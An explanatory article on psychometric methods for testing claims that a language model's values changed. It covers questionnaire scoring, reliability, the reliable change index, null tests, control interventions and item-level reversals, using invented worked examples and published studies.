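# Item-level inconsistency as a test of claims that a language model's values were changed

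## What it means to say that a model's values changed

A value questionnaire is a list of statements that psychologists use to find out what a person cares about. The person rates each statement on a fixed scale, and the ratings are combined into scores for values such as tradition or concern for others. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some train or instruct a model to give a value more weight, have it fill in the questionnaire before and after, and take a higher score for that value as evidence that the model's values changed.

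Item-level inconsistency is disagreement among the individual answers behind a score. The score may rise while some answers move in the opposite direction, two answers may contradict each other, or the model may give reasons for one answer and then pick another. Such inconsistency only sometimes undermines the claim that the model's values changed. To tell when it does, we need to know how answers are combined into a score, and we need a definition of "values" under which a score could measure them incorrectly.

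### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A common choice is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed to measure ten basic values. An *item* is one question or statement on a questionnaire, and each of the PVQ's 40 items is a short portrait of a person. One item, reprinted in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), starts "It is important to her to be rich." The respondent picks one of six answers. In the version that *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used, they run from "Not at all like me" (scored 1) to "Very much like me" (scored 6).

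The score for a value is the average rating of the items about it. *AI and My Values* (2026) gave human participants a 57-item version of the PVQ. It also subtracted each person's average rating over the whole questionnaire from each of their value scores, to correct for people who rate everything high or everything low.

Agreeing with a questionnaire item can mean more of a trait or less of it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, illustrate this with neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset. Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item such as "I worry about things" means more neuroticism, while agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item such as "I keep my cool" means less. Before averaging, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting each one from the sum of the lowest and highest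 ratings. On a 1-to-5 scale, an answer of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4. The *scale score* is the average after this flip. Meyer and colleagues point out that many widely used questionnaires contain few or no reverse-keyed items. On those questionnaires, a habit of agreeing with everything produces the same score as a strong trait.

To give a language model a questionnaire, researchers put each item in a prompt. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) prints one such prompt for a short personality test. It tells the model to rate how well a statement describes its personality, using one of five phrases from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", and warns that any other words or characters make the response invalid. Researchers must also decide whether to ask all the items in the same conversation. Meyer and colleagues asked each item in a fresh context, so the model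 could not see its earlier answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) ran the whole questionnaire in a single session to evaluate how consistent the answers were. It also compared prompts that ask for only a number with prompts that ask for a justification first.

Researchers can get a model's answer to an item in more than one way. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software can always pick the most probable token, which gives the same text every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. When the software draws at random, researchers usually ask the same item several times and average the answers.

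Researchers can also use the model's token probabilities instead of its text. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) took the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" and rescaled them to add up to one. For models that do not expose these probabilities, it used ten samples at temperature 1. The average rating can give a different impression from the most probable answer. A model that puts 60% on a rating of 4 and 40% on a rating of 2 has an average rating of 3.2, but its most probable answer is 4.

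Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, describe a third method, which scores the probability of a complete answer such as "A. Strongly agree" instead of the letter alone. They also warn that small samples can miss unlikely options. Temperatures below 1 make these options even rarer, so an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7, a common setting.

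### Ways to move the score

An *intervention* is anything researchers do to change a model. The easiest is a prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) preceded the conversation with a short profile that read "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition of stimulation. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, a persona or trait description reliably shifted a model's scores on personality questionnaires in the intended direction. It adds that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, or reordering the answer options, also shifts the scores.

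*Activation steering* changes a model's internal computation while it runs. Han and colleagues collected responses to thousands of real user queries and had another model sort the responses by whether they expressed a given value. They then averaged the internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activations. Adding the direction for universalism, Schwartz's term for concern for all people and nature, raised the model's PVQ score for that value, most strongly when they added it in the middle layers.

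*Fine-tuning* permanently alters a model by training it further on chosen examples. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing the ten Schwartz values and recorded how three models rated them from 1 to 6. For each value, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to rate statements about that value 1 and to keep its old ratings for all other statements. On statements not used in training, ratings for the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, depending on the model, while ratings for the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56. They also fine-tuned a copy on the same prompts with no ratings changed, as a *control intervention*, which repeats the procedure without the content that is supposed to change the value.

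A drop of more than two points on a six-point scale is large. But both the training and the test consisted of ratings, so a model could pass the test by learning a rule about which numbers go with which statements. Nie and colleagues were aware of this and also tested behaviour outside the questionnaire, with mixed results across models and values.

### Following values through training

Most interventions are meant to change a particular value, but ordinary training can also shift a model's answers on contested questions without anyone intending it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how this happens during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, followed by preference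 optimization, in which it learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better.

Bhatia and colleagues used 550 open questions instead of a rating scale, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The model wrote five responses to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each response was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases and found 92% agreement. Bhatia and colleagues defined the model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance over that topic's questions. *Drift magnitude* is the change in this average between two points in training. *Drift time* is the fraction of training that passes before the average comes close to its eventual peak or low.

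Supervised fine-tuning shifted the stances early, and sometimes by a lot. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts matched the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets are usually used to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them views on immigration.

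Preference optimization on two popular datasets changed the model's stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which seems slightly too strong, since support on the topic of climate change rose by 0.27 under one algorithm, SimPO. They plausibly attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, whose better and worse responses mostly differ in style and length, and rarely in stance. They also built 9,453 pairs of responses that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive responses were preferred. PPO barely changed the stances, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

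The study is good evidence that training data can shift a model's answers on contested topics. It is less clear that the model's values changed, because the study defines a value as the average stance, so any change in the average counts as a change in values. Bhatia and colleagues themselves offer a mundane explanation for the rise in neutrality after training on WildChat. The responses in that dataset came from GPT-3.5, a model known for refusal-style, neutral answers. A model that has learned to hedge will hedge about immigration and many other topics. An average over 50 questions also doesn't show whether the stance moved on most of them or on a dozen.

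### What would have to change

When people say that somebody values honesty, they expect it to show in more than one situation. Saying that a model's values changed is likewise a claim about a *disposition*, a stable tendency to answer and act in a certain way across wordings, formats and situations. Definitions in the research literature are similar. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as a stable, latent (not directly observable) structure of preferences that its subjective judgments reflect across many contexts. Meyer and colleagues hold that a profile describes a model only if it recurs across items, framings or tasks.

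A model with stable values can still answer the same subjective question differently from one run to the next, so Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and described each model by a distribution of answers. The variation is just as visible outside questionnaires. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) labelled the values that three Claude models expressed in 309,815 real conversations and placed the results on four axes, such as warmth against rigor. The models differed, but the largest average lean on any axis was 0.24 standard deviations, which is small compared with the variation between conversations. A change of disposition is therefore a shift in the distribution of answers, and a few answers that go against it are to be expected even when the shift is real.

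In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, *reliability* is the share of variation in scores that is systematic rather than random error. *Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects what it is said to measure. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) states the standard rule that a valid test has to be reliable. A reliable test can still be invalid. For example, a model that answers 4 to every item, whatever the item is about, gets a perfectly repeatable score that carries no information about its values.

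Psychologists assume that human traits are fairly stable, so they usually blame a low reliability score on the questionnaire. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, point out that with language models, either the questionnaire or the model may be at fault. They also note that researchers use "reliability" to mean different things. Some treat a model as one individual and check whether its answers stay the same when the format changes. Others treat it as a population, giving it hundreds of personas and computing the same statistics they would for a group of people. High reliability across personas does not guarantee that a model's answers will stay the same when the format changes.

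A claim that a model's values changed requires a measure that is valid both before and after the intervention. For example, a questionnaire could be a fair measure of a model's concern for animals until someone trains the model on questionnaire answers, and a poor one afterward.

### Four explanations for one raised score

Suppose a model's score for concern for animals goes up after fine-tuning. The model's disposition may have changed, so that it now gives animals' interests more weight however the question is asked. Or the change may be in a *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one option regardless of content. The best-known kind is acquiescence, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as endorsing whatever a question asserts. Training that makes a model more agreeable will raise its score on any scale where most items are forward-keyed,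 meaning that agreeing with them raises the score.

Scores may also have changed on only some items, for instance because the training text discussed only farming. Finally, the model may not have changed at all, and the second batch of samples may have scored higher than the first by chance. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a model might care a little more about animals and also have become more agreeable.

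The scale score does little to separate them, as an invented example shows. A model rates eight items on concern for animals from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Items 1 to 6 are forward-keyed. Items 7 and 8 are reverse-keyed, and their answers are flipped before scoring. Each answer is an average over many samples, so half points can occur. Before the intervention, the scored answer to every item is 3.0, so the scale score is also 3.0. Afterwards, the scale score is 3.5. The table shows four sets of changes in the scored answers that could produce this increase.

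| Invented item | Keying | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The suffering of farm animals matters a great deal. | forward | +0.5 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2. Farm animals should have room to move freely. | forward | +0.5 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3. It is wrong to test cosmetics on animals. | forward | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 4. Sparing animals pain is worth paying more for food. | forward | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
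| 5. Hurting a wild animal is as bad as hurting a pet. | forward | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 6. The law should protect fish from needless pain. | forward | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Animal pain matters only when it affects people. | reverse | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 8. Treating injured wild animals is a waste of money. | reverse | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum of changes** | | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| **Scale score, before → after** | | 3.0 → 3.5 | 3.0 → 3.5 | 3.0 → 3.5 | 3.0 → 3.5 |

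In pattern A, every answer shifts half a point towards more concern for animals. On items 7 and 8, the model therefore agrees less than before, with raw answers of 2.5. In pattern B, the model agrees one point more with every statement, including the one that animal pain matters only when it affects people. Flipping the answers to items 7 and 8 turns the extra agreement into a one-point loss on each. In pattern C, the model goes from 3 to 5 on the two statements about farm animals and gives its old answers to the rest. In pattern D, four items rise, three fall and one stays the same, and the model now rates the suffering of farm animals higher but their need for room lower.

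The changes in each column add up to 4, an average of 0.5 across the eight items. Any other eight changes with the same sum would give the same scale score. Drawing more samples would make the estimate of 3.5 more precise, but a researcher would still need the eight separate answers to see how each item changed.

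## How far a score moves when the values have not changed

In the invented example, the score for concern for animals rose from 3.0 to 3.5. An unchanged model could produce the same rise, because its answers vary with the random draw, the wording of the prompt and sometimes the order of the questions. Before interpreting the rise, a researcher has to know how large a difference these factors alone produce. Psychologists have the same problem with patients, who rarely get exactly the same score when they retake a test.

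### True score and error

Classical test theory, the traditional theory of psychological measurement, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a respondent would get over infinitely many repetitions of the test. The error is the difference between a single score and that average. A true score is not necessarily valid. If a model tends to agree with every statement, that tendency is part of its true score because it shifts the average.

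When errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability, r, is the true scores' share of the total, which leaves a share of 1 − r for the errors. Taking the square root of the error variance gives the typical size of the error in one score, the *standard error of measurement* (SEM):

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

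SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores, a measure of how far respondents' scores lie from the group average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 SEM of zero.

In a before-and-after comparison both scores contain an error, so the error in the difference is larger by a factor of √2. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, used this to decide whether a therapy patient had changed by more than an imprecise test would produce. Their *reliable change index* is

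index = (score after − score before) / (√2 × SEM)

The reliable change index divides a patient's change in score by the standard error of the difference between two scores. Only about 5% of patients who had not changed would get an index above 1.96 or below −1.96. Jacobson and Truax (1991) give the example of a patient who goes from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of the difference is 4.74 and the index is 3.16, so they count the change as reliable.

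Suppose the invented animal scale has an SD of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8. Its SEM is 0.6 × √0.2 = 0.27, and the denominator is 0.38. The rise of 0.5 has an index of 1.32, which is below the cut-off of 1.96. On this scale, a model's score would have to change by 0.74 to pass. Some researchers use looser cut-offs. *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* lists 1.65 and 0.994 as alternatives. The invented rise would pass the lower one, but so would about a third of all unchanged respondents.

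An index of 1.32 doesn't show that the model stayed the same. It only means that the test is too imprecise to tell.

### Reliability among models, personas or runs

The SD and reliability of a human questionnaire come from a group of people. For a single language model, it is unclear what the group should be. Researchers can give the questionnaire to many models, to one model playing many personas, or to one model repeatedly without changing anything.

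Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave each of nine models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Most models' answers were highly repeatable, and a model's profile in one run resembled its profiles in other runs much more than it resembled other models' profiles. This is good evidence that the questionnaires can tell these nine models apart. It is weaker evidence that they can detect a half-point change in one model's score, because even an imprecise test can tell apart models that differ a lot.

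With an SD of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8, the error variance is 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072. Suppose someone adds models with more extreme views, so that the SD doubles to 1.2 while the error stays the same. Reliability rises to 1 − 0.072/1.44 = 0.95, but the test is no more precise, because the SEM is still 0.27. A researcher who combines the 0.95 with the old SD of 0.6 will get an index of 2.64 for the same rise of 0.5, and will wrongly call the rise reliable. The SD and the reliability have to come from the same group.

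A model's answers can also vary between runs when it plays a persona. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer survey questions as 340 simulated respondents, ten times each. The reliability coefficient across these runs ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. This coefficient measures how consistently a model distinguishes the respondents from one another, but it doesn't directly measure how the model answers without a persona.

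Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, computed both kinds of stability for the same models. They gave each model the PVQ after short conversations on unrelated topics, such as chess or grammar. When Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct played 60 characters from Tolkien's books, the ranking of the characters on a value correlated only 0.43 on average between topics. Without a persona, the ranking of the ten values within the model's own profile correlated 0.84. Neither correlation should be used in the reliable change index for one value. For example, if an intervention raised all ten values by a full point, their ranking would not change, so the second correlation would be perfect.

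The simplest option is to repeat the questionnaire with one unchanged model. Its true score is the same every time, so all the variation is error and the classical reliability is zero, however precise the test. This doesn't matter here, because the SD of the repeated scores is itself the SEM and no reliability coefficient is needed. If the invented 0.6 were the SD of single runs, a rise of 0.5 from one run to another would have an index of 0.59. If each score were instead the average of 50 runs, the same rise would have an index of 4.17.

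However, repeated runs measure only the sources of error that the researcher lets vary. *Beyond Persona Prompting* reran its questionnaires with new random seeds and avoided calling the result test-retest reliability. When people retake a test, their circumstances and state of mind have also changed. New seeds capture only the noise from sampling answers, which depends on the temperature. If the software always picks the most probable token, the SEM can be zero, and then any change, however small, looks reliable.

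*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the reliable change index to single questions in a knowledge test. Each model answered 2,000 questions ten times, and Cacioli estimated reliability by splitting the ten answers in half. Reliability was 0.97 for Llama 3, mostly because the model always got some questions right and always got others wrong. The resulting threshold, based on the average error across questions, counted a difference of two correct answers out of ten between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 as reliable. But if both versions get a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about 50% of the time by chance. The average error is too small for questions that a model answers inconsistently, and questionnaire items with middling answers can have the same problem.

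Copying a reliability figure from a test manual is no safer. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, warns that the standard error of measurement (SEM) is not a fixed property of a scale, and notes that researchers still disagree about which reliability coefficient to use. Even for people, reliability is often below 0.8. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, computed it for 889 datasets of test and questionnaire answers and found that 30% or 52% fell below 0.80, depending on the definition.

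### Random draws, wording and order

A score varies for at least three reasons. The model may give a different answer to the same prompt, it may answer differently if the prompt is reworded, and a different set of items might have produced a different average. Sampling more answers to each prompt reduces only the first kind of error.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) separately measured how much a score moves when the same prompt is repeated and when details that should not matter are changed. They let models choose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and estimated the sure payment at which each model was indifferent. For Claude Opus 5, repeating the same prompts gave a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens. Swapping the order of the options shifted the estimate by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure payments together instead of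 one at a time shifted it by 1.46. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four frontier models, but larger numbers here mean less stability.) A researcher who repeated only one version of the prompt would have seriously underestimated the error.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, nearly all of these differences were close to zero. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the improved stability to newer models calculating the gamble's expected value. No such calculation exists for how much the suffering of fish matters, so the stability may not extend to questions like that one.

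The most extensive questionnaire evidence comes from Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave 25 open-source models two personality questionnaires with 71 items in total, and collected more than two million answers. Each model answered the questions in 250 random orders, at temperature 0 to minimize variation from random sampling. Larger models were more consistent, but even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewording the questions increased the variation further for the four models in that comparison with at least 50 billion parameters. Letting models reason before answering also increased it in most cases.

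The order of the questions could matter because each one followed the earlier ones in the same conversation. If researchers ask every question in a fresh context, as Meyer and colleagues did, the order has no effect.

The standard deviation of 0.3 is for single answers. A scale score averages several answers, and how much this helps depends on whether the errors move together. If a new order shifts each item of the invented eight-item scale independently, the scale score has a standard deviation of 0.3/√8 = 0.11, and the threshold for a change between two orders, at 1.96 standard deviations of the difference, is 0.29. If the new order shifts all eight answers up or down together, averaging doesn't help and the threshold is 0.83. The rise of 0.5 would exceed the first threshold but not the second. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour,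 which is a lot to infer from the variation in single answers. Their results do show that one run in one order, before and after an intervention, is not enough to show that a model's values changed.

Language can also move a score. In Shao and colleagues' study, models scored higher on loyalty and authority and lower on fairness in Chinese than in English. These shifts were systematic, so averaging many runs in one language would not reveal them.

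### Comparing each item with itself

Pattern D from the invented table shows why the choice of items matters. Its eight changes were +2, −1, +1.5, −1, +1.5, 0, +2 and −1. With enough samples, we can be almost certain that the average answer to these eight items rose by 0.5. But the researcher wants to make a claim about concern for animals, which other questions would have measured equally well. If the scale had left out items 1 and 7, the average change would have been zero.

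Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of uncertainty in tests of ability. Prediction noise comes from different answers to the same question, and averaging repeated answers reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, so repeating the same ones does not reduce it. A researcher who cares only about those specific questions can ignore data noise, but not one who claims that a model's values changed, because that claim extends beyond the questions asked.

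Items also differ in how easy they are to agree with, and this can hide a real change. Suppose the eight invented items had started at 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4, and each had then risen by half a point. A test that treats the old and new answers as two unrelated groups sees a difference of 0.5 between two widely spread sets of numbers, and gives a t of only 1.25. (The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error.) A *paired* analysis subtracts each item's old answer from its new one and finds the same half-point rise eight times. The variance of a difference shows why this works:

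Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 × Cov(after, before)

The covariance is large when items that scored high before the intervention also score high afterwards. Subtracting it removes differences between items that the intervention did not cause.

Wang gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, of which a model gets about half right. Without pairing, two models' scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

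For pattern D, the eight changes have a standard deviation of 1.39. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 0.49, so t = 0.5/0.49 = 1.02. With 7 degrees of freedom, t would have to exceed 2.36 to be significant at the 5% level.

Resampling gives a similar answer with fewer assumptions about the distribution. The researcher draws eight changes at random from the eight observed, allowing repeats, and averages them. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average depends on which items happened to be on the scale.

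| Invented pattern | Average change | SD of the eight changes | Paired t | Resamples with no rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every item shifts equally | 0.5 | 0 | not defined | 0% |
| B. More agreement with everything | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 | 11% |
| C. Only the farm items rise | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 | 10% |
| D. Items move in both directions | 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 16% |

Only pattern A gives clear evidence of a rise that would extend to similar items. Its t is undefined because the changes do not vary, which would almost never happen in real data. Patterns B and C have the same t, although one comes from a general habit of agreeing and the other from two statements about farm animals. The paired test measures how much the changes vary but not which items moved, so a researcher still has to check the items.

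Eight items are also very few. If changes are as spread out as in pattern D, a scale needs a little over thirty items for an average rise of 0.5 to be significant. So a t of 1.02 doesn't rule out a real change, and testing for one would take more items.

Psychologists choose items deliberately and don't draw them at random from a pool, which makes the exact percentages in the table less trustworthy. Lee notes that working out how far scores generalise to other items requires alternate versions of the test or an explicit account of the content it should cover. But ignoring the effect of item choice means assuming that any other eight items would have given the same average change, which seems a much worse assumption.

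A formula shows where additional effort would help. Suppose a researcher asks k items in w wordings, with n samples for each combination, and uses the same items and wordings before and after. If the sources of error are independent, then

error variance of the change = 2s²/(k × w × n) + v²/w + d²/k

Here s is the standard deviation of single answers to the same prompt, v is how much the average change varies between wordings, and d is how much the change varies between items. With invented values of s = 0.8, v = 0.3 and d = 0.93, the standard error is 0.45 for eight items, one wording and 50 samples. A hundred times as many samples would reduce it by less than 0.01. Using ten wordings would reduce it to 0.34, and also using sixteen items would reduce it to 0.25.

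Pairing requires answers to the same item before and after fine-tuning, and models don't always give them. Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 13% of items overall, with rates from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If a fine-tuned model stops answering an item on which it used to score low, its scale score goes up even if every other answer stays the same. Researchers should compute the change only from items answered both times, and report the missing ones separately.

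### Null tests

A researcher can also measure the noise directly with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The test uses the procedure planned for the real comparison, and any difference it finds between the samples is noise.

Medical researchers use a similar method with patients. *Determination and comparison of the smallest detectable change* examined four questionnaires that people with shoulder problems filled in twice, about two weeks apart. The researchers assumed that the shoulders had not changed in that time and used the differences in scores to estimate the SEM. The *smallest detectable change* is then 1.96 × √2 × SEM, which is the threshold from the reliable change index expressed in the questionnaire's units. For the invented scale, it is the 0.74 computed earlier.

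A researcher who holds a language model's weights can keep the model fixed, and so does not have to assume that the respondent stayed the same. The researcher can run the questionnaire on the unchanged model 200 times, form 100 pairs of runs, and record the difference between the scores in each pair. The smallest detectable change is the size that only 5% of these differences exceed. If the real comparison averages 50 samples per item, each of these runs should too. Any wording or order that will differ between the before and after runs must also differ within the pairs.

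Models behind a company's interface are less convenient because the company may update them without notice. Cacioli cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. If the before and after measurements are months apart, the researcher should run the original model again at the end.

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) used a null test in an audit of deception. A simulated user held 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also judged whether each conversation was free of deception. It judged that 82% were in the baseline run. Three reruns with the same scenarios produced rates from 82% to 87%, and the researchers treated smaller movements as noise. Giving the baseline conversations to a different judge could raise the rate to 95%. So if a researcher changed the judge between the before and after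 measurements, an unchanged model could appear to have become much more honest.

Three reruns are too few to show the full range of the noise, because a fourth rerun of the same model has roughly an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three.

A null test also does not measure the error from choosing the items, because both samples use the same ones. Pattern D could easily pass a null test if the researcher drew enough samples, but its paired t would still be 1.02.

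### Training on something else

Passing a null test shows that the intervention changed the score, but not that the content of the intervention was responsible. Fine-tuning alters a model's weights whatever the training text is about, and this alone might change how the model fills in a questionnaire. To rule this out, researchers need a control intervention, such as fine-tuning a copy of the model on its own old ratings, as Nie and colleagues did.

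*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a control can matter. The test has 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong", each with four answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It produces a social and an economic score, each from −10 to +10. The researchers fine-tuned each of four small open models (versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3) on eight datasets.

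Each of the four tasks had a pair of datasets, a politically neutral one that served as the control and one with a lot of political content. The summarisation pair was scientific papers and news, and the classification pair was film reviews and political news articles. Kamal and colleagues then gave every model the test with ten different prompts and eight combinations of generation settings. After they discarded tests with unusable answers, 2,693 remained.

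Training on the neutral datasets shifted the scores about as often as training on the political ones, which suggests that political content was not what moved them. Four models, four tasks and two scores give 32 comparisons between the original model and a neutrally trained one, and the difference was statistically significant in 26 of them. For the political datasets, it was significant in 24 of 32. Mistral's scores shifted significantly after training on each of the eight datasets.

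Individual answers also changed about as often after neutral training as after political training. For Llama, the share that changed was between 29% and 51% after neutral training and between 38% and 46% after political training. Some of these changes are probably sampling noise, since two runs of an unchanged model would also differ on some answers.

Kamal and colleagues conclude that political content in the training data makes no difference to the outcome, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that it does not affect how often the scores shift. After training on general conversations, 72% of Llama's changed answers moved to the right, while after political conversations, 74% moved to the left. In three of the four tasks, most of Llama's changes went in opposite directions for the two datasets. Political content might explain this, but so might any other difference between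 the datasets, such as length or style. Testing whether the groups differ would also require comparing the politically trained model directly with the neutrally trained one, not just counting significant shifts in each.

Without a control, a researcher can say that a model's score changed after fine-tuning, but not that political content in the training data changed it. Training Mistral on general conversations shifted its economic score. A researcher who fine-tuned it on political conversations and found a significant shift would therefore not be justified in concluding that those conversations changed its politics, even if the shift was real and easy to replicate.

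Psychologists correct for a related problem, the tendency of people to do better on a test the second time. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting*, a study of patients with stents in a neck artery, subtracted the control group's average change before computing the reliable change index:

index = (patient's change − average change in the control group) / (√2 × SEM)

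The same subtraction works for a model. Suppose fine-tuning on neutral text of the same length and format raised the invented animal score by 0.3. Only 0.2 of the original rise could then be attributed to the text about animals, and the index would drop from 1.32 to 0.53. Even 0.53 is slightly too high, because the 0.3 is itself an estimate with an error.

A good control matches the real intervention in everything except the content at issue. For fine-tuning, this means using the same number of examples, format and training settings, ideally with several training runs of each kind. For activation steering, researchers can add a random direction of the same size. For a prompt, they can use a profile of equal length about something irrelevant, such as a taste for jazz. For each item, the researcher then subtracts the change under the control from the change under the real intervention, and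 runs the same paired test on the differences.

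## Items that move against the overall score

An *item reversal* is an item whose scored answer moves in the opposite direction to the scale score after an intervention. In pattern D of the invented example, the score for concern for animals rises by half a point, but the model agrees less that farm animals should have room to move and that sparing animals pain is worth paying more for food. Its scored answer about treating injured wild animals also falls. These reversals seem to count against the claim that the model cares more about animals, but some reversals happen by chance even when the intervention tends to raise the scored answer to every item.

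### How many reversals chance produces

Suppose an intervention raises the average answer to an item by a true amount δ, and single answers to that item have a standard deviation of σ. A researcher runs the questionnaire n times before the intervention and n times after it. Each of the two averages has an error variance of σ²/n, so the difference between them has a variance of 2σ²/n. If the errors are roughly normal, the item appears to fall with probability

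P(apparent reversal) = Φ(−δ / (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

If an item's true shift is 0.5 and σ is 0.8, the invented value used earlier, one run before and one after give the change a standard error of 0.8 × √2 = 1.13. The probability that the measured change has the opposite sign to the true shift is Φ(−0.44), or about 33%. With twenty runs before and twenty after, the standard error drops to 0.25 and the probability to about 2%.

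| Runs before and after | Chance that an item with a true shift of 0.5 appears to fall | Expected reversals among eight such items | Chance of at least one | Chance for an item with a true shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 2.6 | 96% | 43% |
| 5 | 16% | 1.3 | 76% | 35% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% | 21% |
| 50 | 0.1% | less than 0.1 | 1% | 11% |

So a researcher who gives the questionnaire once before and once after should expect two or three reversals on eight items, even if the intervention worked on all of them. (With single whole-number answers, some of these would be ties.)

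Counting reversals is a poor method even with many runs. An item that the intervention does not affect will appear to fall half the time, because its observed change is as likely to be negative as positive. Extra runs make these falls smaller but no rarer. Comparing the size of each fall with its standard error is better. With twenty runs, there is only about a 5% chance that any of eight unaffected items will show a change larger than 0.69 points. The three falls in pattern D are one point each, so sampling noise is a very unlikely explanation. With one run, the same threshold would be 3.1 points, and falls of one point would be indistinguishable from noise.

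A fall that persists over many runs needs another explanation. It could come from the prompt's wording or be a side effect of fine-tuning on any text, which a control intervention would reveal. If only reverse-keyed items fall, as in pattern B, the model may simply have become more agreeable.

### Steering vectors that push answers the wrong way

The most detailed evidence of persistent reversals in language models comes from activation steering. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to analyse steering's effect on each question as well as on the average. It used 40 datasets, most of them collections of 1,000 questions about a single behaviour or attitude, such as willingness to have one's goals changed. Each question has two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour. Such a dataset is in effect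 a very long scale, with each question as an item.

Researchers built a steering vector by attaching the matching and then the non-matching answer to each training question, recording the model's activations at the answer, and averaging the differences. They then added multiples of this vector to the activations of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 as the models answered new questions. On several datasets, steering moved the models in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

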